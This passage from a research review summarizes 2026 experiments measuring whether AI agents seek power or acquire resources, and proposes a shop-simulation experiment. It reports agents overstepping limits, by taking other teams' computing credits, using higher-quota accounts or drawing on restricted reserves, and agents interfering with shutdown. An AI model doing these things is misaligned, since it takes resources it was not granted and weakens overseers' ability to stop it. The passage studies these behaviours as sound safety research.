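Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, came closer to measuring resource acquisition. In some of their seven office tasks, the tempting shortcut was to take another team's computing credits, use an account with a higher quota or draw on a restricted reserve. In others, it was to interfere with shutdown. Agents could nearly always finish the task honestly. The researchers varied one condition at a time, and in one version they made the rule about the shortcut vague.

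Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these. Blocking the honest route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, more than any other change. Making the rule vague and telling the models that success was critical had smaller effects, if any. The tasks were always clear, though, so the experiment tested vague rules rather than vague goals.

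*SysAdmin* (2026) also tested directly for power seeking, including acquiring resources, and found an initial rate of only 1.82%. People checked 51 of the cases an AI judge had flagged and agreed with the judge on 40. Models readily sought power when told to, so the low rate doesn't mean the test couldn't detect power seeking.

Letting an agent keep what it acquires would be more informative. Researchers could give each of several copies of the same model an identical online shop and a small budget. They could tell some copies to maximize profit, some to make the shop better, and some to balance profit against customers' happiness without saying how. After a few simulated months, they could count the money, accounts and permissions held by each copy and by any suppliers or other AI agents it had hired.
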